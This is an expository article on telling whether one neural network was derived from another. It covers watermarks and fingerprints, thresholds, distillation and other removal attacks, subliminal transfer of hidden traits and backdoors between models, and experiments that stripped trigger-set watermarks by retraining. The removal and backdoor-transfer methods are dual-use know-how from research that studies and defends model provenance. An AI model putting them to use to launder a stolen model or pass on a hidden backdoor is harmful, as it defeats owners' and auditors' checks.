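# Linkability of deployed neural networks: how distillation and other removal attacks break the link between a derived model and its source

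## What it means for one model to be linked to another

Linkability is the ability to decide whether one neural network was derived from another or trained independently. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until it does its task well. Training takes data, labour and computing time. Copying a trained network takes much less of each, so owners have reason to ask where a competing network came from.

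Suppose a company trains a network to recognise objects in photographs and sells access to it over the internet. A competitor then opens a cheaper service that gives the same answers on nearly every photograph, including the same mistakes on some of the hard ones. The company wants to know whether the competitor built its model from the company's or trained its own, but it can only send photographs to the service and read the replies. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because two developers who independently train models on the same public dataset will also get models that agree on most photographs and share some errors.

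In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V built their model on another team's, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving proper credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025). That case ended in an admission. In September 2026 OpenAI alleged that its Chinese competitor Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation, a way of training one model on another's answers (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). If the accused developer admits nothing, the accuser needs a test for whether one model was derived from the other.

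Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum define the question precisely in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (preprint 2019, revised 2020). The source model is the owner's original network, and a surrogate model is one derived from it. A reference model does the same task but is trained independently, possibly on the same data. The suspect model is the network under test, which may be either a surrogate or a reference model. A link exists when the suspect model derives from the source model, and linkability is a procedure's ability to decide whether a link exists. This is difficult mainly because a link depends on the model's history, while a test can examine only its present behaviour or weights.

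The preprint gives two uses for such a decision. One is enforcing terms of use. A provider that sells access to a model cannot stop customers from deriving surrogates, but it can forbid this by contract if there is some way to detect a breach. The other is tracing defects. If an auditor finds a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular inputs set off) or a bias in a source model, its surrogates may have inherited the defect and need to be found. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) names the same two uses and describes the consequences of errors. A false positive can lead to a lawsuit against an innocent developer or make a team retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it, while a false negative leaves a faulty model in service.

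### Classifiers, labels and confidence scores

Most of the early work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, usually an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for experiments, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cat, dog and automobile. ImageNet has more than a million in 1,000 classes. The class name attached to an image is its label. A ground-truth label is the correct one, normally supplied by a person, and a predicted label is the one the classifier gives. Test accuracy is the share of images not used in training for which the two labels match.

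The classifier's last layer computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the confidence scores, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Some services return all the scores, and others return only the top label.

### Ways of deriving a surrogate

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a small network that would take less computation to run but perform like a large one, or like an average of many. Their method, which they named distillation, trains the small network (the student) to reproduce the confidence scores of the large one (the teacher). The scores for wrong classes give the student information about how the teacher generalises that a label alone doesn't contain. For example, a good classifier will rarely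 mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it gives that mistake a far higher probability than mistaking the car for a carrot.

Ordinary scores make the information hard to learn from, because the probabilities of wrong classes sit so close to zero. Hinton and his co-authors therefore soften them with a temperature T. For logits z, the probability of class i is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

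With T = 1 this is the usual softmax. Take a photograph of a BMW and a three-class teacher with logits 8, 4 and 0:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

The order of the classes stays the same. At T = 1 the garbage truck is about 55 times as probable as the carrot, but even large relative errors in the student's probabilities for these two classes would barely affect the training loss. At T = 4 the two wrong classes together have a third of the probability, so errors on them affect the loss more. The student minimises the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's softened scores and q is the student's own at the same temperature. When the temperature is very high, this amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. After training, the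 student goes back to T = 1.

Training a small network to match a larger one's scores can make it much more accurate. On handwritten digits, Hinton and his colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's scores at a temperature of 20.

A distilled student need not contain any of its teacher's weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) treats a network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which a differently built network can learn. This was meant as engineering advice, but it also describes how to copy a model that one can only query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) defines model extraction as an attack that aims to duplicate a model's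 behavior through queries, without prior knowledge of its weights or training data. The paper demonstrates the attack on the online services of BigML and Amazon, and shows that withholding confidence scores does not remove the danger.

The security literature often separates two versions of the procedure. In retraining, the attacker starts from a freshly initialised network and uses the source model's ordinary outputs as labels. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compares watermarks and removal attacks, lists retraining as possible through an interface alone. It uses "distillation" only for the version with a temperature, which it classes as needing access to the source model's internals because that version rescales the logits. In the broader sense of the word, retraining is also distillation.

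An attacker with a copy of the weights has quicker options, such as fine-tuning and pruning. Fine-tuning continues training the network on more data. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) distinguish four forms, depending on whether the attacker updates only the last layer or all layers, and whether the last layer starts from its existing weights or from random values. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, which makes the network smaller. The attacker often fine-tunes afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

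A lightly fine-tuned network has nearly the same weights as its source, while a distilled student may have a different architecture and share no weights with it. The definition of a link counts all these methods as derivation because each gives the surrogate's maker something from the source model that would otherwise have required labels and training. If only shared weights counted, anyone could escape the definition by distilling. Nikolić and colleagues define provenance more narrowly, as derivation by "lighter customization such as fine-tuning", and their test relies on the observation that such changes leave a model's output close to its parent's. That scope is reasonable for tracking reuse on a public model platform, but it excludes distillation, which worries providers that have never released their weights.

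### Watermarks, fingerprints and what the verifier can see

To detect a link, the owner needs something that surrogates have and reference models lack. A watermark is a signal that the owner deliberately puts into the model for this purpose. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner picks 100 abstract images, assigns each a random class, such as "automobile", and trains the network on these pairs along with the normal data. The pairs form a trigger set, which the owner keeps secret. The marked CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned class for all 100 images, and its accuracy on the ordinary test set did not drop (93.81%, against 93.42% for an unmarked model).

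A fingerprint, in the original sense, is a trait that the owner finds in a finished model without changing it. For example, an owner might search for inputs on which the source model makes unusual errors and record its answers. Lukas and colleagues proposed a fingerprint of this type in their preprint. Fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy, and an owner can use it even if they planted nothing in the model before release, but it requires the model to have a distinctive trait.

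Usage has since changed. Xu and colleagues observe that language model researchers increasingly call planted triggers fingerprints too, so they use "fingerprint" as the general term, with "intrinsic" for traits the model already has and "invasive" for signals the owner embeds. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) follows the newer usage. Its "fingerprint" is a statistical watermark that the owner trains into the model's weights, and it appears only when the verifier's questions fall within a secret domain, such as French text. The older distinction is more useful for judging removal attacks, because an attacker who removes a planted behavior may not have affected the traits the model already had.

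A test also depends on what the verifier can access. With white-box access, the verifier sees the suspect model's weights and internal computations, and can check for a message written into the weights. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and see outputs. *VertMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for specialised language models, objects to white-box schemes on practical grounds, since ownership checks often concern services that people reach only through an interface, where the verifier can't see the weights. A suspected copyist has little reason to share them. The attacker's access to the source model is a separate matter. In the preprint's setting, the attacker may have the source model's full weights, while the owner can only query the suspect model, and only a limited number of times. The reasoning is that a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker will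 also hold against one who knows less.

### The verification game

Lukas and colleagues, in the 2021 comparison, write the contest between owner and attacker as a game of the kind that cryptographers use:

1. Training produces two accurate models without a watermark. One goes to the owner and the other stays aside as the reference model.
2. The owner plants a watermark in the first, which becomes the source model.
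3. The attacker derives a surrogate from the source model.
4. A coin toss picks the surrogate or the reference model, and the owner receives it without learning which it is.
5. The owner runs the test and declares the model a surrogate or not.

The attacker wins if the owner does no better than guessing. For a fingerprint, there is no second step, and the expected answers are the source model's answers on the chosen inputs.

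The test itself is a count. Let x₁ to xₙ be the secret inputs and y₁ to yₙ the expected answers. The retention of a suspect model S is the share that it reproduces:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) = y_i]$$

The owner sets a threshold θ and declares S a surrogate when R(S) ≥ θ. In a sound test, every surrogate scores at or above θ, which the comparison calls robustness, and every reference model scores below θ, which it calls integrity. Robustness alone does not make a test useful, because a test that declared every model a surrogate would have it.

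A removal attack succeeds if the surrogate stays useful and its retention falls below θ. Lukas and colleagues count a surrogate as useful if it loses at most five percentage points of test accuracy. Adi and colleagues point out that a definition needs some such condition because anyone can remove a watermark by setting all the weights to zero, which leaves a useless model.

They point out another trivial case, which is that an attacker can always train a new model from scratch that is accurate and free of the mark. No watermark could or should prevent this, because the result is a reference model with no link to the source. A definition of attack therefore has to limit the attacker so that copying has some advantage over training from scratch, and researchers have chosen different limits. Adi and colleagues restrict computing time, as is standard in cryptography. Both papers led by Lukas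 allow unlimited computing but restrict correctly labelled data, because they argue that someone with plenty of it could train a model honestly and would have no reason to steal one. The preprint gives the example of medical images, for which an attacker may have no reliable source of correct labels, and mentions that paying people to label data is expensive. Unlabelled images are easier to get, and an attacker can label them by querying the source model.

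An attack that succeeds in experiments with only unlabelled images and the source model's answers is a real threat to linkability. Success is weaker evidence of a threat if the attack also needs most of the correct labels, because an attacker who has them could almost do without the source model.

### Working out a threshold

The choice of θ depends on the false-alarm rate the owner will accept. Suppose a ten-class problem has 100 trigger inputs with randomly chosen labels. A model that was not trained on the trigger set should match each label with probability 1/10, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 × 0.1 = 10 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If the owner accepts a false alarm on 5% of independent models, the normal approximation puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at 10 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 14.9, or about 15 matches. This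 is slightly too low, because under the exact binomial distribution 7.3% of independent models would reach 15 matches and 4.0% would reach 16.

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 7 of the 100 triggers, one standard deviation below the mean. Lukas and colleagues found that the schemes they compared came without a method for setting thresholds, so they estimated thresholds by running 100 random trigger sets of this type against 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the estimated threshold was 0.1504.

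To bring a surrogate's score below a threshold of 15, an attacker must make it forget most of the triggers. The source model scores 100, and a surrogate that forgot 70 of the triggers would still score more than six standard deviations above chance. The owner can therefore set a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an owner who tests twenty unrelated services should expect to accuse one of them falsely, which is a poor basis for a lawsuit. Requiring 20 matches lowers the rate to about 0.2% and still catches any surrogate that retains at least a quarter of the triggers.

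The calculation holds only when the expected answers are arbitrary. In some watermarks, the queries are slightly altered photographs and the expected answer is the correct label, which an ordinary model is supposed to miss because of the alteration. A reference model that resists such alterations will then match without any link, and for one scheme of this type the comparison's threshold was 0.53. Fingerprints have a similar problem because independently trained models share many weaknesses, especially when they learned from the same data. In such cases an owner has to measure the baseline on real reference models. Instead of using a fixed threshold, Nikolić and colleagues test whether the suspect agrees with its alleged parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated control models. The result then depends on which control models are chosen, and if they resemble the alleged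 parent too little, an unrelated suspect will look like a copy.

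## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

A verifier can recognise a distilled surrogate only by a property the surrogate inherited from the source model. Much of what can be inherited is predictable from how distillation works, without running experiments.

### The replies as the only route

Lukas and colleagues point out in their preprint that an attacker who retrains reuses only the source model's labels, so a fingerprint or watermark can reach the student only through those labels. If two source models differ greatly inside but give identical replies to the attacker's queries, they lead to identical students, provided that training uses the same random choices, including the student's initial weights.

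Information theory makes this precise. Let K be the owner's mark, for example a randomly drawn list of trigger labels. Let A be the full record of queries and replies, and S the finished student. The mark influences the replies and the replies influence the student, with no other path between them, so K → A → S is a chain. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(K;S) \le I(K;A)$$

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent. The inequality means that the student can't contain more information about the mark than the replies did, and no method of training or testing can restore what the replies lacked. It still holds if the attacker chooses later queries based on earlier replies, since A includes both. It does not hold if the attacker starts from the source model's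 own weights, because those weights can also carry information about the mark to the student.

An attacker usually receives more than enough information to copy a watermark. A ten-class service that returns only the top label can reveal up to 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits in 50,000 replies, while the labels of a 100-image trigger set amount to about 332 bits. But the mark can reach the student only if the replies to the attacker's queries depend on it. If they don't, the student is independent of the mark and matches about 10 of the 100 triggers, just as a reference model would. Adding triggers or lowering the threshold then can't help the owner, because the mark creates no difference between the student and a reference model.

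### Marks that ordinary queries never touch

The argument is strongest against marks in the weights. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) describes a scheme that writes the mark into the least significant bits of each weight. A network with 880,000 weights can hold 17.6 million bits this way, and its test accuracy drops by only 0.14%. The drop is small because those bits hardly affect the network's outputs, so a student trained on the outputs learns little about the mark. Other schemes use the signs of the weights, or a statistical bias that the owner reads with a secret matrix. A retrained student has new weights, and perhaps a different number of them, so the verifier cannot read any of these marks from them.

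A trigger set changes outputs only on inputs that the attacker has no reason to send. Someone copying a classifier of animals and vehicles will query it with photographs of animals and vehicles, not with the owner's secret abstract images. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, base their attacks on the hypothesis that trigger inputs lie apart from ordinary data. According to Yang and colleagues, the weights that memorise the triggers are also almost independent of those used for the main task, and distillation has to preserve only the main task.

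Training on the triggers also shifts weights that the network uses for ordinary inputs, so its ordinary replies may change slightly. I(K;A) is therefore probably small but not exactly zero for a trigger set, which leaves open whether a student can learn that small amount of information.

An owner can also deliberately move the mark into the ordinary replies. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, train the source model to use the same features for marked inputs as for normal ones. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (2022) adds a signal to the predictions the service returns. The limitations that paper lists are the ones we would expect from the inequality. Detection works poorly when marked replies are a small part of the student's training data, and it may fail when the attacker makes only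 a few queries. If the service returns confidence scores, an attacker can keep the top label and discard the rest, which erases the mark before training begins.

### Inherited errors

The replies also contain the source model's errors, which nobody planted. A source model with 90% accuracy gives about 5,000 wrong labels in 50,000 replies, and the student learns from them as if they were right. Which inputs a model gets wrong depends partly on random choices in its training, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. The errors therefore carry information about the particular source model, and a student that learns them will tend to make similar errors on new inputs. The attacker lacks the correct labels, so it can't easily filter the errors out.

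The following numbers are invented. An owner takes 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, of which the source model gets 100 wrong, and counts how often two suspect models give the same label as the source:

| | Source right (900) | Source wrong (100) | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees | 870 | 70 | 940 |
| Reference model agrees | 870 | 30 | 900 |

The surrogate agrees with the source model on 94% of all the photographs and the reference model agrees with it on 90%, a difference too small to be convincing evidence of a link. The gap is much wider on the source model's errors, of which the surrogate repeats 70% and the reference model 30%. The reference model repeats that many because some photographs mislead any classifier, such as a blurred deer that looks like a horse. The surrogate repeats those errors too, along with many others that have no such general cause.

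If a reference model repeats each error independently with probability 0.3, the count has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6. A count of 70 is almost nine standard deviations above that mean. With a threshold of 50, the owner would wrongly accuse about one reference model in 45,000 and would miss a surrogate even less often. A single repeated error is weak evidence, because it is only 7/3 times as probable for a surrogate as for a reference model, so the test depends on counting many errors.

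These error rates are too optimistic because real errors are not independent. A reference model trained on the same data as the source model might repeat 45 of the source model's errors instead of 30, so the owner has to measure the baseline here too. The owner can also search for inputs on which the gap is wider than on natural errors, as Lukas and colleagues do with conferrable adversarial examples.

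### When the errors run out

Lukas and colleagues point out that no black-box fingerprint can tell two perfect classifiers apart from their top labels alone. Both give the correct label every time, so a copy and an independent model behave identically. Real classifiers approach this limit as their accuracy rises and their errors become rarer. To collect 100 errors, an owner needs about 1,000 inputs with known correct labels at 90% accuracy, but about 100,000 at 99.9%. Two models' confidence scores may still differ when their labels agree. Their labels may also differ on deliberately altered inputs, where a model with perfect accuracy on ordinary data can still fail.

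A similar problem arises when the attacker queries the source model with its own training data. Models are often much more accurate on that data than on new inputs, so the replies contain few errors for a student to learn. Lukas and colleagues limited the overlap between the owner's and the attacker's data for this reason, so their results apply to an attacker who queries mostly with other images.

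The preprint also assumes that the source model is the only one available for its task. An attacker who can copy several sources can let the copies vote, a method that Lukas and colleagues credit to Hitaj and co-authors. On a trigger input, one copy may give the marked label, but the others outvote it. Natural errors suffer too. Keep the invented rates and suppose the attacker copies three sources, so that one copy repeats 70% of our source model's errors and the other two repeat 30% each. If the errors are independent, the majority repeats

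$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7^2) + 0.3 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.38$$

of them, or 38 in 100, against 30 for a reference model. With five sources the figure falls to 27, below the reference model, because the vote corrects errors that a single model would make. The vote derives from every one of its sources, yet a test tied to one of them no longer finds the link. The assumption of a unique source is plausible for an unusual medical classifier, but much less so where several companies sell similar models.

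### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. This challenges the assumption, made so far, that ordinary replies carry almost nothing planted elsewhere. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenter instructs a language model to love a certain animal, such as the cat, has it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes another copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asks it for its favourite animal. Li, Ying and colleagues ran this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The model named the cat in 3.1% of answers before training,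 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it as a local result about the student's first step. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and training has moved the teacher a small distance Δ away. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the chosen inputs respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by

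$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product δ·Δ is positive when the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the chosen outputs do not differ. The inputs don't have to be related to the trait. The proof requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, so that the same J appears twice and forms a square. If the student starts elsewhere, most of the difference in outputs comes from the different starting points, and the student's step may have no component along Δ.

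The theorem covers one small step, while training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps with a small network for handwritten digits. Besides ten outputs for the digits, the network had three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55.28% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% by chance. At a typical step, the direction that improved the match was almost perpendicular to the one that would improve digit recognition (mean cosine 0.0075), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component from each step, accuracy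 fell to 10.14% while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, so the small alignment caused the transfer. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, the student reached 75.16% with shared initial weights and 9.52% with different ones.

Zhang and Chen also ran an experiment that comes closer to a watermark. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then taught a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher was trained only to match its outputs on digits. The clothing images therefore resemble a trigger set that the attacker never queries. In a very narrow network with four hidden units, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and this share fell as the network became wider. In small convolutional networks, the usual type for images, it was close to zero. Even shared starting weights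 therefore give a classifier's owner little help if the attacker sees only ordinary outputs on ordinary inputs.

For language models the evidence conflicts. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small add-on (a method called LoRA), and that it usually disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. They argue that it doesn't transfer between models because different models represent concepts differently. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer with all weights in training, and also between models with different initial weights. They counted the runs in which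 a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. These are some of their results for students that saw only the teacher's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
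| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared initialisation is thus not strictly necessary, but the effect is much weaker without it. But when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students built on the teacher's own base model. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, however, so they directly exposed part of the trait. When the researchers left the animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and there was almost none from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

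This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the preference reached the student through the teacher's replies, but it undermines the assumption that replies on one subject contain nothing about another. For linkability, the attacker's starting point matters in practice. The theorem does not cover a student that starts from fresh random weights. A student built on the same public base model as the source may inherit more, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in this way. Still, a trigger set may be harder to pass on than a liking for cats, because it consists of many arbitrary answers that would each have to survive, rather than a single broad tendency.

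### Must unremovable marks exist?

Cryptographers have proved that some programs can carry a mark that no efficient attacker can remove. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) shows how to mark pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. An attacker who holds the marked program can't produce an unmarked one that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs. Liu and Zhandry (2024) observe in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* that provably secure schemes seem limited to cryptographic programs like these.

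The reason for the restriction matters for neural networks. Suppose a marked program differs from the original on very few inputs, and an attacker can learn the function from examples. Random queries will almost surely miss those inputs, so the replies will match those of an unmarked program, and a program learned from them can't contain the mark. This attack fails on pseudorandom functions because nobody can learn them from examples. Classifiers lack that protection, since they were learned from examples in the first place. A network's mark could still survive, because two separately trained networks differ in their ordinary errors, so a marked network need not agree with an unmarked one on almost every input.

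For some simple functions, an attacker can neutralise a backdoor without training a new model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that black-box access is enough, without detecting the backdoor, if the labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from one other, more technical class. If f is linear, for example, the attacker can compute f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r, so the model never receives the trigger x itself. The paper leaves open whether real-world data often has such structure.

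Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask what must exist for classification tasks in general. Their tasks have two classes and inputs of n bits, and a task is a probability distribution over pairs of an input distribution and a correct labelling. They measure each party's resources by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary logical operations it can perform. If circuits of size S can learn the task to error ε < 1/2 with high confidence, then at least one of these exists:

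- **A watermark.** An owner of size S produces a classifier with error at most ε and a set of secret queries. A remover whose size grows more slowly than √S/log S receives the classifier itself, but can neither answer the queries with error of at most 2ε nor tell them from ordinary inputs. Someone with the owner's resources who trains independently can answer them.
- **An adversarial defence.** A defender of size proportional to S produces a classifier with error at most ε and a detector that lets ordinary inputs pass. No attacker whose size grows more slowly than √S/log S can push the error above 7ε without setting off the detector.
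- **A transferable attack.** An attacker of size S produces queries that look like ordinary inputs, and on which every opponent of size S has an error above 2ε.

The proof treats watermarking and removal as a zero-sum game. If the remover does well enough at the game's equilibrium, its strategy yields an adversarial defence. Otherwise there is either a watermark or a transferable attack, which by definition differ in whether anyone with the owner's resources can answer the queries. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) restates the formal theorem's further conditions. Circuits of size on the order of √S/log S must already be large enough to learn the task and to read a model and an input. In the long run, the defence, watermark or attack may exist for only a third of input lengths n.

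This watermark resists only removers with roughly the square root of the owner's resources, which is weaker than an owner facing distillation would want. It could not resist a remover with the same resources as the owner, because the definition requires that an independent developer with those resources can answer the queries, and the remover could do the same without the stolen classifier. In one of the paper's constructions, the owner's resources are proportional to d/ε and the remover's are d/100, where d measures the complexity of the task. An attacker who distils has enough computing power to train a model but lacks correct labels. The theorem limits the remover's computing power but not its access to labels, so it neither guarantees nor rules out a watermark that survives distillation.

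*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that an attacker can remove a mark from a generative model's output, such as a statistical pattern in its text, using one tool that makes small random changes to the output and another that judges whether its quality has dropped. The attacker makes repeated changes, keeping only those that preserve quality, until the mark is gone. Someone who trains a student on a model's text could in principle remove the mark this way first. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that the second tool can't exist in general for program code, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what a prompt asked. An attacker may manage with a tool that is right most of the time, but the 2023 proof does not cover that case.

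## The experiments that first removed watermarks by distillation

In 2018 three research groups proposed marking classifiers with trigger sets, and each argued that a thief would find the mark hard or unprofitable to remove. Adi and colleagues used secret abstract images with random labels. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tried three kinds of trigger. Four members of that IBM team also patented the method, and their patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), lists the three kinds as meaningful content added to ordinary images, images unrelated to the task, and a fixed pattern of noise. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2018) also added content to images as the owner's signature.

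When the triggers are images with added content or noise, the network learns the rule that any image carrying the pattern belongs to one chosen class, so the owner can make new triggers at will. Abstract images follow no such rule, so the network has to memorise an arbitrary label for each one.

The patent's test for theft is lenient, treating a remote service as running the owner's model if a reply to a trigger query includes any of the assigned labels. It would wrongly flag an unrelated ten-class model on about one unrelated image in ten, which is why Adi and colleagues count matches over 100 images.

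### Claims about removal and cost

Adi and colleagues formalize their claim as a property they call persistency. Suppose an algorithm can turn the marked model into an equally accurate one without the mark in time t. The mark is persistent if, in effect, the same algorithm would also produce an accurate model in time t from any other model, however bad, so that having the marked model saves the remover no time. Their proof that nobody can remove the watermark assumes that the backdoor is persistent, and their evidence that this holds for real networks is experimental.

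Those experiments tested fine-tuning as the most probable attack, because it needs less data and computing power than training a new model. The simulated attacker had as many training images as the owner and trained for as long. Models that had learned the triggers from the start of training kept nearly all of them, while models that learned them only after ordinary training kept fewer. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the second group's score on the triggers fell sharply when the attacker reset the last layer and then updated the whole network.

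Part of the mark survived even a change of task. After fine-tuning on STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, the CIFAR-10 model still gave 72 of the 100 assigned answers and the CIFAR-100 model gave 62. But the experimenters put the original output layer back before testing, which an owner who can only query a service can't do. All of these attacks also start from the marked weights, so they don't test what happens when an attacker discards those weights.

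The other two groups argued that the attack would be impractical. Guo and Potkonjak held that transferring what a model has learned takes about as many resources as training, so an attacker with the necessary resources and expertise would simply have built their own model. Molloy and colleagues argued that the attack would need too many queries. Tramèr and colleagues had used about 100 queries per parameter to copy a small two-layer network, and at that rate VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would take 13.8 billion. IBM publicised the method, and Marc Stoecklin, one of its inventors, told VentureBeat that the company had for the first time a robust way to prove that someone had stolen a model.

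Shafieinejad and colleagues answer that the cost argument leaves out the work of preparing data. They cite a 2016 survey by the company CrowdFlower, in which data scientists reported spending about 80% of their time preparing and managing data. An attacker who lets the source model label the images avoids much of that work, even if training costs the same.

The survey is weak support for this because CrowdFlower sold data preparation, and because an attacker may also have to collect and clean images. Labelling alone still takes considerable time. If a person needs five seconds per image, labelling 25,000 images takes about 35 hours, while the slowest attack in the study ran for about four hours.

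### Retraining on the marked model's answers

The study appeared in June 2019, with a revision in November. Its main experiments use CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Shafieinejad and colleagues divided each training set in half. The owner trained a marked model on one half, with correct labels. The attacker sent the unlabeled images from the other half to the marked model and kept only the final label from each reply. The attacker then trained a new network on these images and labels, using the owner's architecture but random initial weights. The attacker never saw a trigger, a correct label or any of the owner's weights.

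They repeated this for three kinds of trigger. The first was a set of training images with the word TEST written at a fixed place, and the second was a set with one fixed pattern of random noise added. They drew both sets equally from all ten classes and gave each set a single label. The third was a set of 100 abstract images, divided among the ten classes. Each source model gave the assigned label on nearly 100% of its triggers.

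| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Retention | Training the source (minutes) | Retraining attack (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, text | 0.3 | 9.6% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.2 | 8.5% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, abstract images | 0.3 | 8.6% | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, text | 3.7 | 8.1% | 166 | 244 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 2.4 | 3.4% | 178 | 208 |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 3 | 20% | 112 | 158 |

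Guo and Potkonjak were right about computing time. The attack was never faster than training the source model, and in one case it took almost twice as long. The argument from queries was much weaker, because the attack took only 20,000 to 30,000 queries on networks with more than a million parameters, for which the rule of 100 queries per parameter gives over 100 million. An attacker who only wants similar accuracy does not have to determine every parameter of the original.

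Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that the attacks remove the marks completely "with no sacrifice on classification accuracy". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the surrogates lost 2.4 to 3.7 points of accuracy. This loss is within the five points that Lukas and colleagues later allowed for a useful surrogate.

### How much of the mark remained

The 20% retention for abstract images on CIFAR-10 is inconsistent with the claim of complete removal. The surrogate gave the assigned answer for about 20 of the 100 trigger images, compared with 10 expected by chance. By the binomial calculation in the first section, an unrelated model would match that many or more only about 0.2% of the time, and a test with a threshold of 16 matches would have detected this surrogate. The study defines full removal as leaving only a negligible share of matches beyond chance, but the excess here is 10% of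 the trigger set.

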